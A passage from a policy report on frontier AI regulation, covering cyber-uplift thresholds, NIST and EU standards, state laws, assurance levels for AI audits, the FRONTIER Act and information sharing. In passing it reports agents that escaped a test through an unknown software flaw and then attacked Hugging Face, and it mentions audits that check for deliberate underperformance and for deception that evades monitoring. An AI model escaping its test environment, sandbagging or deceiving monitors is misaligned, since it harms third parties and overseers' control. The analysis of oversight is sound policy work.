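| Evidence | Model version, safeguards, tools, full logs, dropouts and an analysis plan written in advance | Proof that the model did not hold back |
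| Review date | Six months, or sooner if the developer changes the model, its tools or who can get it | Which changes are small enough to ignore |

The threshold is the weakest part. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, plausibly between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. If novices made 200,000 attempts a year instead of 20,000, the threshold would fall to 1 point. Even a trial that found no difference would then need about 4,900 people in each group to show that the model met it.

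A trial also can't measure how many more people would attempt an attack once they had the model. If the number doubled to 40,000 and 20% succeeded, the damage would be $4 billion, and the model would have added $3 billion instead of $1 billion. The added damage also depends on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an "exposure" factor, which is lower when only approved customers have access and can be higher when anyone can download the weights. They describe their values for this factor, like the others in their risk model, as illustrative. When they tried the same method on biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any number.

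The choice of comparison group can also make the requirement useless. If novices in the comparison group could use last year's models, a developer could release five models in a row that each raised the success rate by 4 points over the one before. All five might pass, even though together they would have raised it by 20 points. The regulator should therefore compare every model against a baseline of no generative AI, as Google DeepMind does in its cyber threshold.

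Even a perfect version of the test would cover only novices. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which relied on estimates by human experts and by AI models used in their place, found no clear link between attackers' skill and how much AI increased the risk they posed. So measuring how much AI increases the risk from professional criminals would require a separate test, with volunteers who are much harder to recruit.

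### NIST and CAISI

On 24 November 2026, NIST published a first draft of guidance on evaluating uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. It will take comments until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term federal agencies have been under orders to use for AI since September, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

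In January, CAISI published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. CAISI wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". On 9 November, NIST released a draft that defines terms for attacks on AI systems, especially agents, so that later standards can use the same vocabulary. NIST has also published the findings of a workshop on incident management.

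Some of NIST's other work is less related to these dangers. In July it announced a platform that grades models on data it supplies exclusively (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).

All of this guidance is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Turning it into a formal standard would take much longer, usually 24 to 36 months after a standards body accepts a proposal. At that pace, a standard on uplift proposed and accepted in March 2027 would be published between March 2029 and March 2030. Models can improve a lot in a single year, as UK AISI's cyber tests showed. NIST tries to shorten the process with "Zero Drafts", early texts that it prepares for standards bodies to develop. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*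 (2026) cites them as a response to industry's urgent demand for faster standards.

NIST is at least working in a sensible order, because it can define terms and describe good experiments before anyone knows the right threshold. Faveri and colleagues also list early standards for definitions and measurement among the lessons from industries such as nanotechnology and telecommunications. But CAISI has to pay for both this work and its testing from a small budget.

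### Europe's late standards

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act came into force. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) counted 15 published standards and 25 projects under way, including international standards that the two bodies had adopted. It concluded that neither the existing nor the planned standards on robustness, meaning how well a system copes with errors and unexpected conditions, would satisfy the request. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that the set was still incomplete in August 2026.

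The request concerns "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Many makers will certify their own systems, and *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that they need concrete standards to do it. Because those standards were late, the EU postponed legal protections that legislators had already agreed on. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and systems built into regulated products until 2 August 2028, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, so the delays are 16 and 12 months.

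The EU found a faster route for general-purpose models. The AI Act lets developers use a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in about nine months, with comments from roughly a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

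The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". It asks developers to:

- write a safety framework and review it at least once a year;
- assess the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation;
- define levels of risk they will not accept, with a safety margin;
- send the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market.

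This has most of the parts of the worked requirement, but developers choose the threshold and the size of the margin themselves. The early signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way.

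The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before it gained these powers (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

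On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments and security. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter in which three non-profits and their supporters urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check. The unit has 36 people and no agreed tests, so it would find it hard to check every major model.

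### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more directly on companies' own safety frameworks. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Both laws also require companies to report serious incidents.

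Before these laws, a company that broke a promise in its framework risked mainly embarrassment. Now it risks a penalty, though a tiny one for a company with billions in revenue. The laws also avoid putting into statute a number that could soon be wrong. And since a company in California must explain how it incorporates national and international standards, any useful new standard would affect its framework without a change in the law.

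Until then, the company decides what it has to comply with. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that raises novices' success rate by more than 5 points, and another sets its limit at 30. If both release models that raise it by 20 points, only the first breaks the law. This gives lawyers a reason to recommend loose or vague promises.

Existing frameworks differ a good deal. Anterola and colleagues cite METR's finding that 9 of 12 published policies set capability thresholds and 8 set conditions for stopping development. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what the model can do, such as automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target, whereas Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic dropped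 cyberattacks as a category from its main safety policy in February 2026, although it continued to test for them. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds*, the company's separate compliance framework describes levels of cyber risk but does not explicitly tie them to thresholds.

Anterola and colleagues warn that such differences encourage a race to the bottom, because a company with strict rules will feel pressure to match a rival whose rules are weaker or harder to check. They propose a common minimum that any company could exceed, but neither state law contains one.

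### Bad advice about passwords

Setting a minimum standard too early can do lasting damage, as it did with passwords. In 2003 Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, wrote the agency's guidance on choosing them. He had wanted data on the passwords people used but could find little, so he relied heavily on a paper from the 1980s. The guidance led organisations to demand capitals, numbers and symbols, and to make people change their passwords regularly.

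People responded by making small, predictable changes. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter, 2010) examined old accounts at the University of North Carolina and found that an attacker who knew an old password could work out the new one within seconds in at least 41% of cases. NIST advised against both practices in 2017, the year Burr told the *Wall Street Journal*, "Much of what I did I now regret." NIST's 2017 text used the words "should not", which it did not change to "shall not" until 2025, 22 years after Burr wrote the original.

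The password rules lasted partly because they were easy to check. An auditor could easily see whether a system forced people to change their passwords every 90 days, but not whether the new passwords were hard to guess. AI standards could go wrong in the same way if they rewarded a high refusal rate on a fixed list of questions, which an auditor can check quickly and a developer can train a model to achieve.

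Without a standard for frontier models, each developer sets its own limit. People would not have chosen good passwords without guidance either, but the password case is a reason to be careful about which parts of a standard to settle first. Burr's mistake was to prescribe specific behaviour without evidence that it worked. A standard that told developers how to run an uplift trial and which results to disclose would do less harm if flawed than one that set a threshold now, and it would produce the data needed to set one. Regulators may still need a provisional threshold before the data are good enough. They could give it an expiry date, so that keeping it would require a new decision.

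## Independent audits, certification and who supervises the auditors

A hospital choosing between two AI models can read both developers' safety frameworks, but it can't see whether either company follows its own. An outside certification body can check this using evidence that the hospital never sees. The more often that body passes companies that should have failed, the less the hospital should rely on its certificates.

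### How much a pass tells a buyer

When buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they stop paying extra for the good ones. The economist George Akerlof called this a "market for lemons", after the slang for a bad used car. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same applies to AI, where a developer that spends heavily on safety can't charge more for it. It cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

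Asking companies to publish more would help only a little. As Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out, a company that documents its model's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, rivals and anyone who might sue, while a company that says little avoids those risks. An auditor can study the weaknesses in private and publish a conclusion, but the buyer then has to trust the auditor.

A certificate is more reliable when the auditor passes fewer violators. Suppose 100 developers say they meet a standard and 80 of them do. An auditor passes 95% of those 80, which is 76 developers. If the auditor is strict and passes only 10% of the 20 violators, 2 of them also get a certificate, so 76 of the 78 certified developers, or about 97%, meet the standard. If the auditor is lenient and passes 40% of the violators, 8 of them get a certificate, and the share that meets the standard falls to 76 of 84, or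 about 90%.

In symbols, let *c* be the share of companies that comply, *t* the auditor's pass rate for those companies and *f* its pass rate for violators. Then

confidence after a pass = *ct* / [*ct* + (1 − *c*)*f*].

| Share of violators the auditor passes | Undeserved certificates | Confidence if 80% comply | Confidence if 50% comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 in 78 | about 97% | about 90% |
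| 40% | 8 in 84 | about 90% | about 70% |
| 95% | 19 in 95 | 80% | 50% |

The drop from 97% to 90% means that four times as many unsafe companies hold a certificate. The damage is worse in industries where fewer companies comply, which is also where buyers most need help. If an auditor passes violators as readily as everyone else, its certificate gives buyers no new information.

Strict auditors can produce the same poor result as lenient ones if companies can shop around. If a violator hires five auditors in turn, each with an independent 10% chance of passing it, and hides every failure, its chance of getting at least one pass is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Companies would therefore need to disclose every audit they start, including those they abandon.

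How auditors are paid also affects what they report. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors regularly reported readings just under the legal limit when the true readings were higher. For some factories, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. A judgement about an AI company's safety is much harder to recheck than a reading from a chimney, so the same reforms might achieve less in AI auditing.

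### What an auditor would examine

The most detailed plan for auditing AI comes from Brundage and colleagues, who published it in January 2026. Many of them work for organisations that could win business from it, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions. Their case for more auditing therefore needs careful checking, although they also propose rules that would restrict their own employers.

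Their audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- people misusing a model, for example in a cyberattack;
- a model behaving in ways that nobody intended;
- theft of or tampering with models and data;
- harm that grows out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave out the last of these. The plan doesn't cover slower changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, and it applies mainly to closed models.

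In each area, the auditor would check the company's claims, then compare its practices with its own policies, the law and best practice elsewhere. The auditor would look at the whole company, because a true finding about one product can mislead. A company may protect its flagship product well while its staff use a more capable version with fewer limits, or secure its public interface but leave its stored weights easy to steal. For example, an audit of GPT-5.6 Sol as customers used it would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

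Auditors would also study the company's computing hardware and decision-making. If a company can't account for a large block of computing time, it may have kept poor records or hidden a training run.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, so that readers know how much an auditor really checked.

| Level | What the auditor can see | What the auditor does | What can still go unnoticed |
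|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited (weeks to a few months) | Several versions of one system through an interface, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | Runs its own tests, attacks the safeguards and interviews key staff | Differences between documents and practice, and anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate (months) | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, records of computing use and staff in several departments | Repeats some of the company's tests, looks for deliberate underperformance and confirms that the tested model is the one in use | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs and skilled fraud |
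| AAL-3, high (several years) | All models, training data and relevant internal messages | Monitors continuously and reviews major decisions as staff make them | Very sophisticated deception, including tampering with the monitoring or the hardware |
| AAL-4, very high (continuous) | Tamper-evident records from all the company's infrastructure | Sends in several independent teams, inspects sites without warning and tests hardware for tampering | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

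At AAL-1, an auditor might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, it might report that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that managers followed their rules for a release. Audits at both levels are good at catching mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch a company that lies well. Against such a company, even the lenient auditor's 40% in the calculation could be optimistic.

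The plan's rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. These sums are very small compared with the cost of building a leading model, so expense is a weak reason to refuse an audit. Qualified people and access are scarcer than money.

AAL-1 is achievable now, and Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January they expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and agreeing on methods. They thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but stressed how uncertain both dates were.

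Evidence since then suggests that AAL-2 is behind schedule. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules because its audits relied on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". In September the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) described reliable evaluations as "notoriously difficult" to construct. The outside investigators who studied the OpenAI agents in August had six days at the company, while AAL-2 calls for months. For now, a buyer can reasonably demand an AAL-1 audit, but has good reason to be sceptical of anyone selling much more.

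Audit certificates would also need to expire. Under the plan, a certificate would name the model version and safeguards it covered, and the auditor would downgrade it after an important change. Nobody has yet agreed on what counts as important. If every small update cancelled a certificate, no product would keep one for long, but a loose rule would let a company change its model a little at a time until the certificate no longer described it.

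### A narrower check and a broader one

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by leading developers, takes a more limited view of outside assessment, treating it as a supplement to a developer's own evaluations that is useful for particular questions. It does not call for examining the whole company. This approach is practical because a biologist can check a test of biological weapons risk without seeing the company's accounts, and fewer outsiders learn its secrets. But if the company chooses the questions, it can leave out those likely to reflect badly on it.

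Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that certification should go beyond auditing a company's safeguards and depend on what happens to the people who use its products, because good internal procedures don't show that the products do any good. They compare this with cars, where buyers rely on crash tests and later incident reports as well as on the maker's methods.

Measuring outcomes is a good way to test an AI tutor, because results from thousands of pupils can show whether it helps them learn. It works poorly for catastrophes, because a model with a 5% chance each year of contributing to one would still have a 95% chance of getting through its first year without doing so. Evidence about outcomes is also available only after release, when it is too late to keep a dangerous model from reaching the public. Company audits for rare disasters could be combined with outcome-based certificates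 for everyday products.

### The FRONTIER Act

The leading proposal in Congress, H.R. 9925, would create two tiers of audit. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the bill on 23 July 2026 with support from the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and divides those developers by size.

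| | Large developers | Very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Size over the past three years | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent |
| Who does the audit | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | A verification organisation with a licence from the Commerce Department |
| What the auditor decides | Whether the company followed its own safety framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |
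| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Who sees the result | The public gets a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and federal officials get copies | The department and the developer get the report together, and the public gets a redacted version within 30 days |
| What follows a failure | Fines of up to $1 million a day for not following the framework | A written response within 14 days, and an emergency order in the worst cases |

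Very large developers would have to meet both sets of requirements. Their verifiers would also assess risks from models that the developers use only internally, which the federal government's current review mostly misses.

The bill has some well-designed details. The verifier sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over a draft that officials never see. If a favourable finding stops being true, the verifier must report the change within seven days. If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, which the officials reviewing the hypothetical Heron model could not do.

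The bill is much less clear about what counts as good enough. Its standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is, but it provides no figures or method. One verifier might accept a small chance of disaster in return for faster medical research while another rejected it, and both could defend their answers. The Commerce Department would have to write minimum requirements for these assessments within 180 days, although frontier models still lack agreed tests and thresholds.

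A developer might also face few consequences for ignoring the verifier's advice. The bill sets fines for refusing access, failing to hire a verifier or misleading officials, but not for rejecting a recommended fix. The department could, however, write rules that make some fixes compulsory. Without an emergency order, the main pressure would come from publicity, since the developer must send officials the verifier's opinion on whether its response is adequate.

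A very large developer would still choose its own verifier, but the department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, and perhaps to recommend every fix they can think of. The bill also protects them from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone can prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Some protection makes sense, because few insurers would cover a small evaluator against a billion-dollar claim. But with most lawsuits ruled out, holding verifiers accountable depends almost entirely on the department's willingness to revoke licences. If it had licensed only two or three verifiers, revoking one licence could leave developers with nobody to hire.

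The process would also be slow. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the department's rules would be due on 28 August and the first annual audits by March 2028. If the department then granted its first licence to a verifier with spare capacity on 1 December 2027, very large developers would have until 1 December 2028 to hire one. The first six-monthly report might not arrive until June 2029.

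Even that start date is optimistic, because the bill had not become law by early December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### The earlier draft and the states

Obernolte and Trahan had published a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, in June, but only as a discussion draft. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the FRONTIER Act as the legislative text for one part of that draft.

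The draft covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and required them to retain a licensed verifier, Cybersecurity Dive reported. CAISI would have certified the verifiers. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the verifiers would have judged both whether a company followed its framework and whether its safeguards were adequate. The FRONTIER Act keeps the adequacy test only for the largest companies. But it counts spending as well as revenue, so it also covers a company that has raised billions and sold very little, which the draft would have missed.

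According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would have let federal and sometimes state attorneys general seek fines, and would have required verifiers to refer cases of imminent catastrophic risk. Its main safety provisions would have expired after three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would also have restricted state laws for three years. States would have gained too little in return if most of that period had passed before the first verifier was ready.

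Illinois and California have moved faster than Congress on AI audits. In July Illinois passed a law that requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported. On 9 September Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws that mainly concern the auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for the state to designate independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

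Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must open the registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. As Newsom's office described them, the laws establish who may audit and how auditors should behave. They do not themselves require annual audits of every frontier developer, so how often audits happen, who sees the results and what the penalties are depend on other laws.

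The definition also limits what a buyer can learn from a Californian audit. SB 53 lets each developer set its own risk thresholds, so an auditor could truthfully find that a company with lax thresholds complies. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 also counted assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as covered audits, which could have supported a more demanding certificate.

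The software industry's trade association opposed both laws, arguing that California was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing. A company that needs a different auditor for each state will pay several times for much the same work. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

A registry also costs money to run. In 2025 the responsible state agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The upper figure equals CAISI's annual budget.

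### Who checks the auditors

The United States had many auditors when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, but Enron's own auditor had missed or tolerated a huge fraud while earning large fees from the company. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can punish them.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It would be a non-profit with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They also propose accreditation by speciality, since a firm good at testing network security may know nothing about biology. The body would judge only the auditors, so a separate law would have to require developers to hire them.

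Vinh Nguyen, in the Council on Foreign Relations article, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have proposed a self-regulatory organisation with wider powers, modelled on FINRA. FINRA is the private body that American brokerage firms must join to deal with the public. It writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Members' fees pay for much of its work, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

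In Nguyen's version, Congress would authorise the AI body and could have the Commerce Department supervise it, working with the Treasury, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The body would certify and fund evaluators, set rules for developers, respond to incidents and enforce standards.

Such a body could hire specialists at salaries that a government office can't match, and companies might share more with it than with a regulator. But the danger of capture is greater than in finance. FINRA has thousands of members, so it depends little on any one firm. A body for frontier AI might have six members, and if they shared the costs equally, each would provide about 17% of its income. Under accounting rules, an auditor's independence starts to come into question when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees.

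Brundage and colleagues point out that aviation leaders championed the US safety law of 1926 because they thought flying would never fully succeed as a business without it. But they also cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. An AI certification body would need a majority of outsiders on its board and a supervisor that could overrule it and publish its reasons for doing so.

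Compulsory funding would help keep the body that supervises AI auditors independent. The PCAOB collects a fee from listed companies by law, so a company that dislikes an inspection can't withhold its money in response. Congress could require a similar fee from AI developers, based on their spending on computing. The largest companies would still pay most of the total, but they couldn't threaten to withhold it.

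Supporters also expect an industry body to write rules faster than a government agency, which is plausible once the body exists. The PCAOB began limited inspections of the four largest accounting firms in 2003, the year after Congress created it. But the PCAOB could borrow auditing standards that accountants had developed over decades, while an AI body would have to write many of its own. The AI body would also need Congress to act first, as the FRONTIER Act does.

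The bill's licensing system is narrower and leaves the power to approve auditors with public officials, so it seems safer to start with. But it relies on the Commerce Department, which has struggled to keep leaders and staff at its existing testing office. If the department can't recruit people who understand frontier models, its licences will be weak evidence of an auditor's competence, and a well-funded industry body may end up vetting auditors anyway.

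### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September

Developers can give auditors access before any law requires it. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving independent evaluators employee-level access to assess safety and security risks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The companies also agreed to let evaluators publish their findings without editorial control, apart from limited redactions of sensitive or legally privileged material.

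"Employee-level" access could mean several things, because an engineer who trains models sees far more than a salesperson, and a security-conscious company limits what each can open. AAL-3 would require authority to examine any system or decision, which few employees have. A promise of access therefore needs to specify which records and systems it covers and how long the evaluator can stay.

The right to redact also needs limits. If a company's lawyers run an internal investigation, many of the resulting documents may become privileged, and those are likely to be the ones that matter most after an accident. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to describe and justify each redaction, and officials could challenge it. Anthropic and OpenAI could start describing and justifying their redactions now.

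Evaluators may not be blunt even when they are free to publish. If they want companies to keep inviting outsiders, they have a reason to be tactful, as the investigators of OpenAI's agents admitted.

Signatories of the administration's Joint Commitment have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, which will give the public one test of whether they do what they promised. A company's announcement that it has hired an auditor will be weak evidence. Stronger evidence would be a published contract, a list of what the auditor saw and at least one finding that the company would have preferred to keep private. In his November plan, Amodei still wanted Congress to require employee-level access, which suggests that he does not expect every rival to grant it voluntarily.

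Neither promise settles who pays the evaluators. Nguyen proposes that AI companies disclose the money and terms behind each review, and that they finance an independent non-profit to fund evaluators, research and certification. An evaluator would then no longer lose income by criticising one developer. The non-profit would still depend on the industry, so companies would need to commit the money for several years and give up any say over who receives it.

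Brundage and colleagues want the field to move away from direct payment by the companies under audit, and would require this change at AAL-3. The FRONTIER Act would let large developers pay their annual auditors as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That condition rules out the crudest kind of pressure, but an auditor can still hope that a favorable report will bring next year's contract.

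Hiring may be the harder problem. Nguyen complains that AI companies lure away evaluators' staff with more cash and shares, and an evaluator hoping for such an offer has a reason to be lenient. This kind of hiring has already gone badly in accounting, where KPMG hired people from its regulator, the PCAOB, and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to check. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the resulting case and a related one about cheating on training exams.

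The usual remedy is a cooling-off period between working for a company and working for its auditor. An earlier version of California's AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from examining a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months, according to LegiList's *AB 1405*. In AI, strict rules could exclude many of the people who know how frontier models work, and many of those people also own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which recent employees can advise on narrow technical questions but can't lead an audit, and lead auditors own no direct stake in the company they examine. To also cover moves from auditors to companies, developers would have to agree not to hire an auditor's staff straight after an audit. They would probably need a law allowing this, because competition authorities disapprove of no-hire agreements between rivals.

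## Sharing information about flaws, threats and incidents

An audit covers one company and can take months. Some of what an AI company learns would help other organisations within hours, such as a flaw in software that thousands of them use or a trick that gets models to assist with an attack. But the company often has good reasons to keep such discoveries to itself.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 produced information about a flaw, a threat and an incident. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test through a previously unknown software flaw, which the software's maker needed to repair. They broke into Hugging Face using methods that other companies could prepare for. Regulators and rival developers could learn from the incident as a whole, in which AI agents attacked a company that had no part in the test.

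Each kind of information has its own channel. People who find flaws that affect many products often report them to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes the reports to the companies that must fix the flaws.

| | Software flaws | Threats | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Whoever finds the flaw, often with an AI model | The company whose model attackers are misusing | The developer of the AI system |
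| To whom | The software's maintainer, or CERT/CC | Rival developers, likely victims and security agencies | A regulator or emergency office |
| How fast | Before attackers find it; finders commonly allow 45 to 90 days for a fix | Hours or days, because attackers change their methods | Between 24 hours and 15 days under the main laws |
| Under what protection | A 2015 US law on sharing, and secrecy until a fix is ready | The same law, and private agreements | Confidentiality rules in the reporting laws |
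| What the recipient does | Writes a fix and distributes it | Blocks the attackers and closes the same gap | Investigates, warns others and may impose a penalty |

A company may have to use several of these routes after one event. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley warns clients that telling the US government about a flaw does not replace reporting an active cyber incident.

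Threat reports can be slow to reach the public. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, were using its coding tool against about thirty organisations. It spent ten days tracing the campaign, closing accounts and warning victims and the authorities, but did not publish a report until November. Until then, other developers would not have known what to look for unless Anthropic had told them privately.

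### Why a company might keep quiet

Suppose one of five developers discovers a way around its model's safeguards that also works on the other four developers' models. It fixes its own model. Telling the others would save each of them $5 million in expected damage, or $20 million in all, but would cost the discoverer $10 million: $6 million in legal risk, $3 million in lost business from bad publicity and $1 million in staff time. The discoverer therefore keeps quiet, even though sharing would leave the five companies $10 million better off overall.

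A safe harbour would remove the legal risk and cut the cost of sharing to $4 million. Adding confidentiality would also remove the bad publicity, leaving only the $1 million in staff time, but staying silent would still cost slightly less.

Reciprocity gives the discoverer a reason to speak. If each developer finds one such weakness a year and they all share, each receives four warnings worth $5 million apiece, or $20 million a year. A developer that hides its own discovery still gets those warnings unless the others find out and expel it. If *q* is the chance that they do, the developer is better off sharing when

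cost of sharing < *q* × $20 million.

| Protection | Cost of sharing | Chance of expulsion needed to make sharing worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | more than 50% |
| Safe harbour | $4 million | more than 20% |
| Safe harbour and confidentiality | $1 million | more than 5% |

Companies can rarely see what a rival has chosen not to report, so a 50% chance of detecting an omission is unrealistic. A 5% chance might be achievable, since employees change jobs and attackers try the same method on several models. Legal protection and reciprocity therefore work much better together than either does alone.

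The arrangement is least attractive to the developer with the best security team. If its four rivals find only one weakness a year between them, that developer's membership is worth $5 million. With a safe harbour but no confidentiality, it would share information only if withholding it carried more than an 80% chance of expulsion. A company like this may need a legal duty to report.

Both protections also have drawbacks. If a safe harbour covered the carelessness that caused a flaw, as well as the act of reporting it, a company could escape responsibility by reporting the flaw. Confidentiality stops customers from learning which developers have the most problems.

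Companies have reason to worry about how governments will use the reports they receive. A threat report from Amazon led the Trump administration to place export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. A developer that finds a similar weakness in its own model can't be sure that officials will use its report only to warn others.

### What happened in American cybersecurity

The US has been trying to solve this problem since 1998, when President Clinton encouraged critical industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres. The banks opened theirs the following year. A bank that spots an attack can tell its centre, which warns the other members without naming the bank. Members pay for much of this work, so the centres tend to serve large companies better than small ones. The centre for state and local governments began charging for membership when the federal government stopped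 funding it in 2025.

According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or one another. Wiley's lawyers say the law also covers confidentiality and protects companies from regulatory enforcement.

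Legal protections did not guarantee that people would share threat information, and sharing fell sharply while they were in force. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of threat indicators passing through the government's automated sharing service fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns. A service that gets most of its material from one contributor can collapse when that contributor loses confidence in it.

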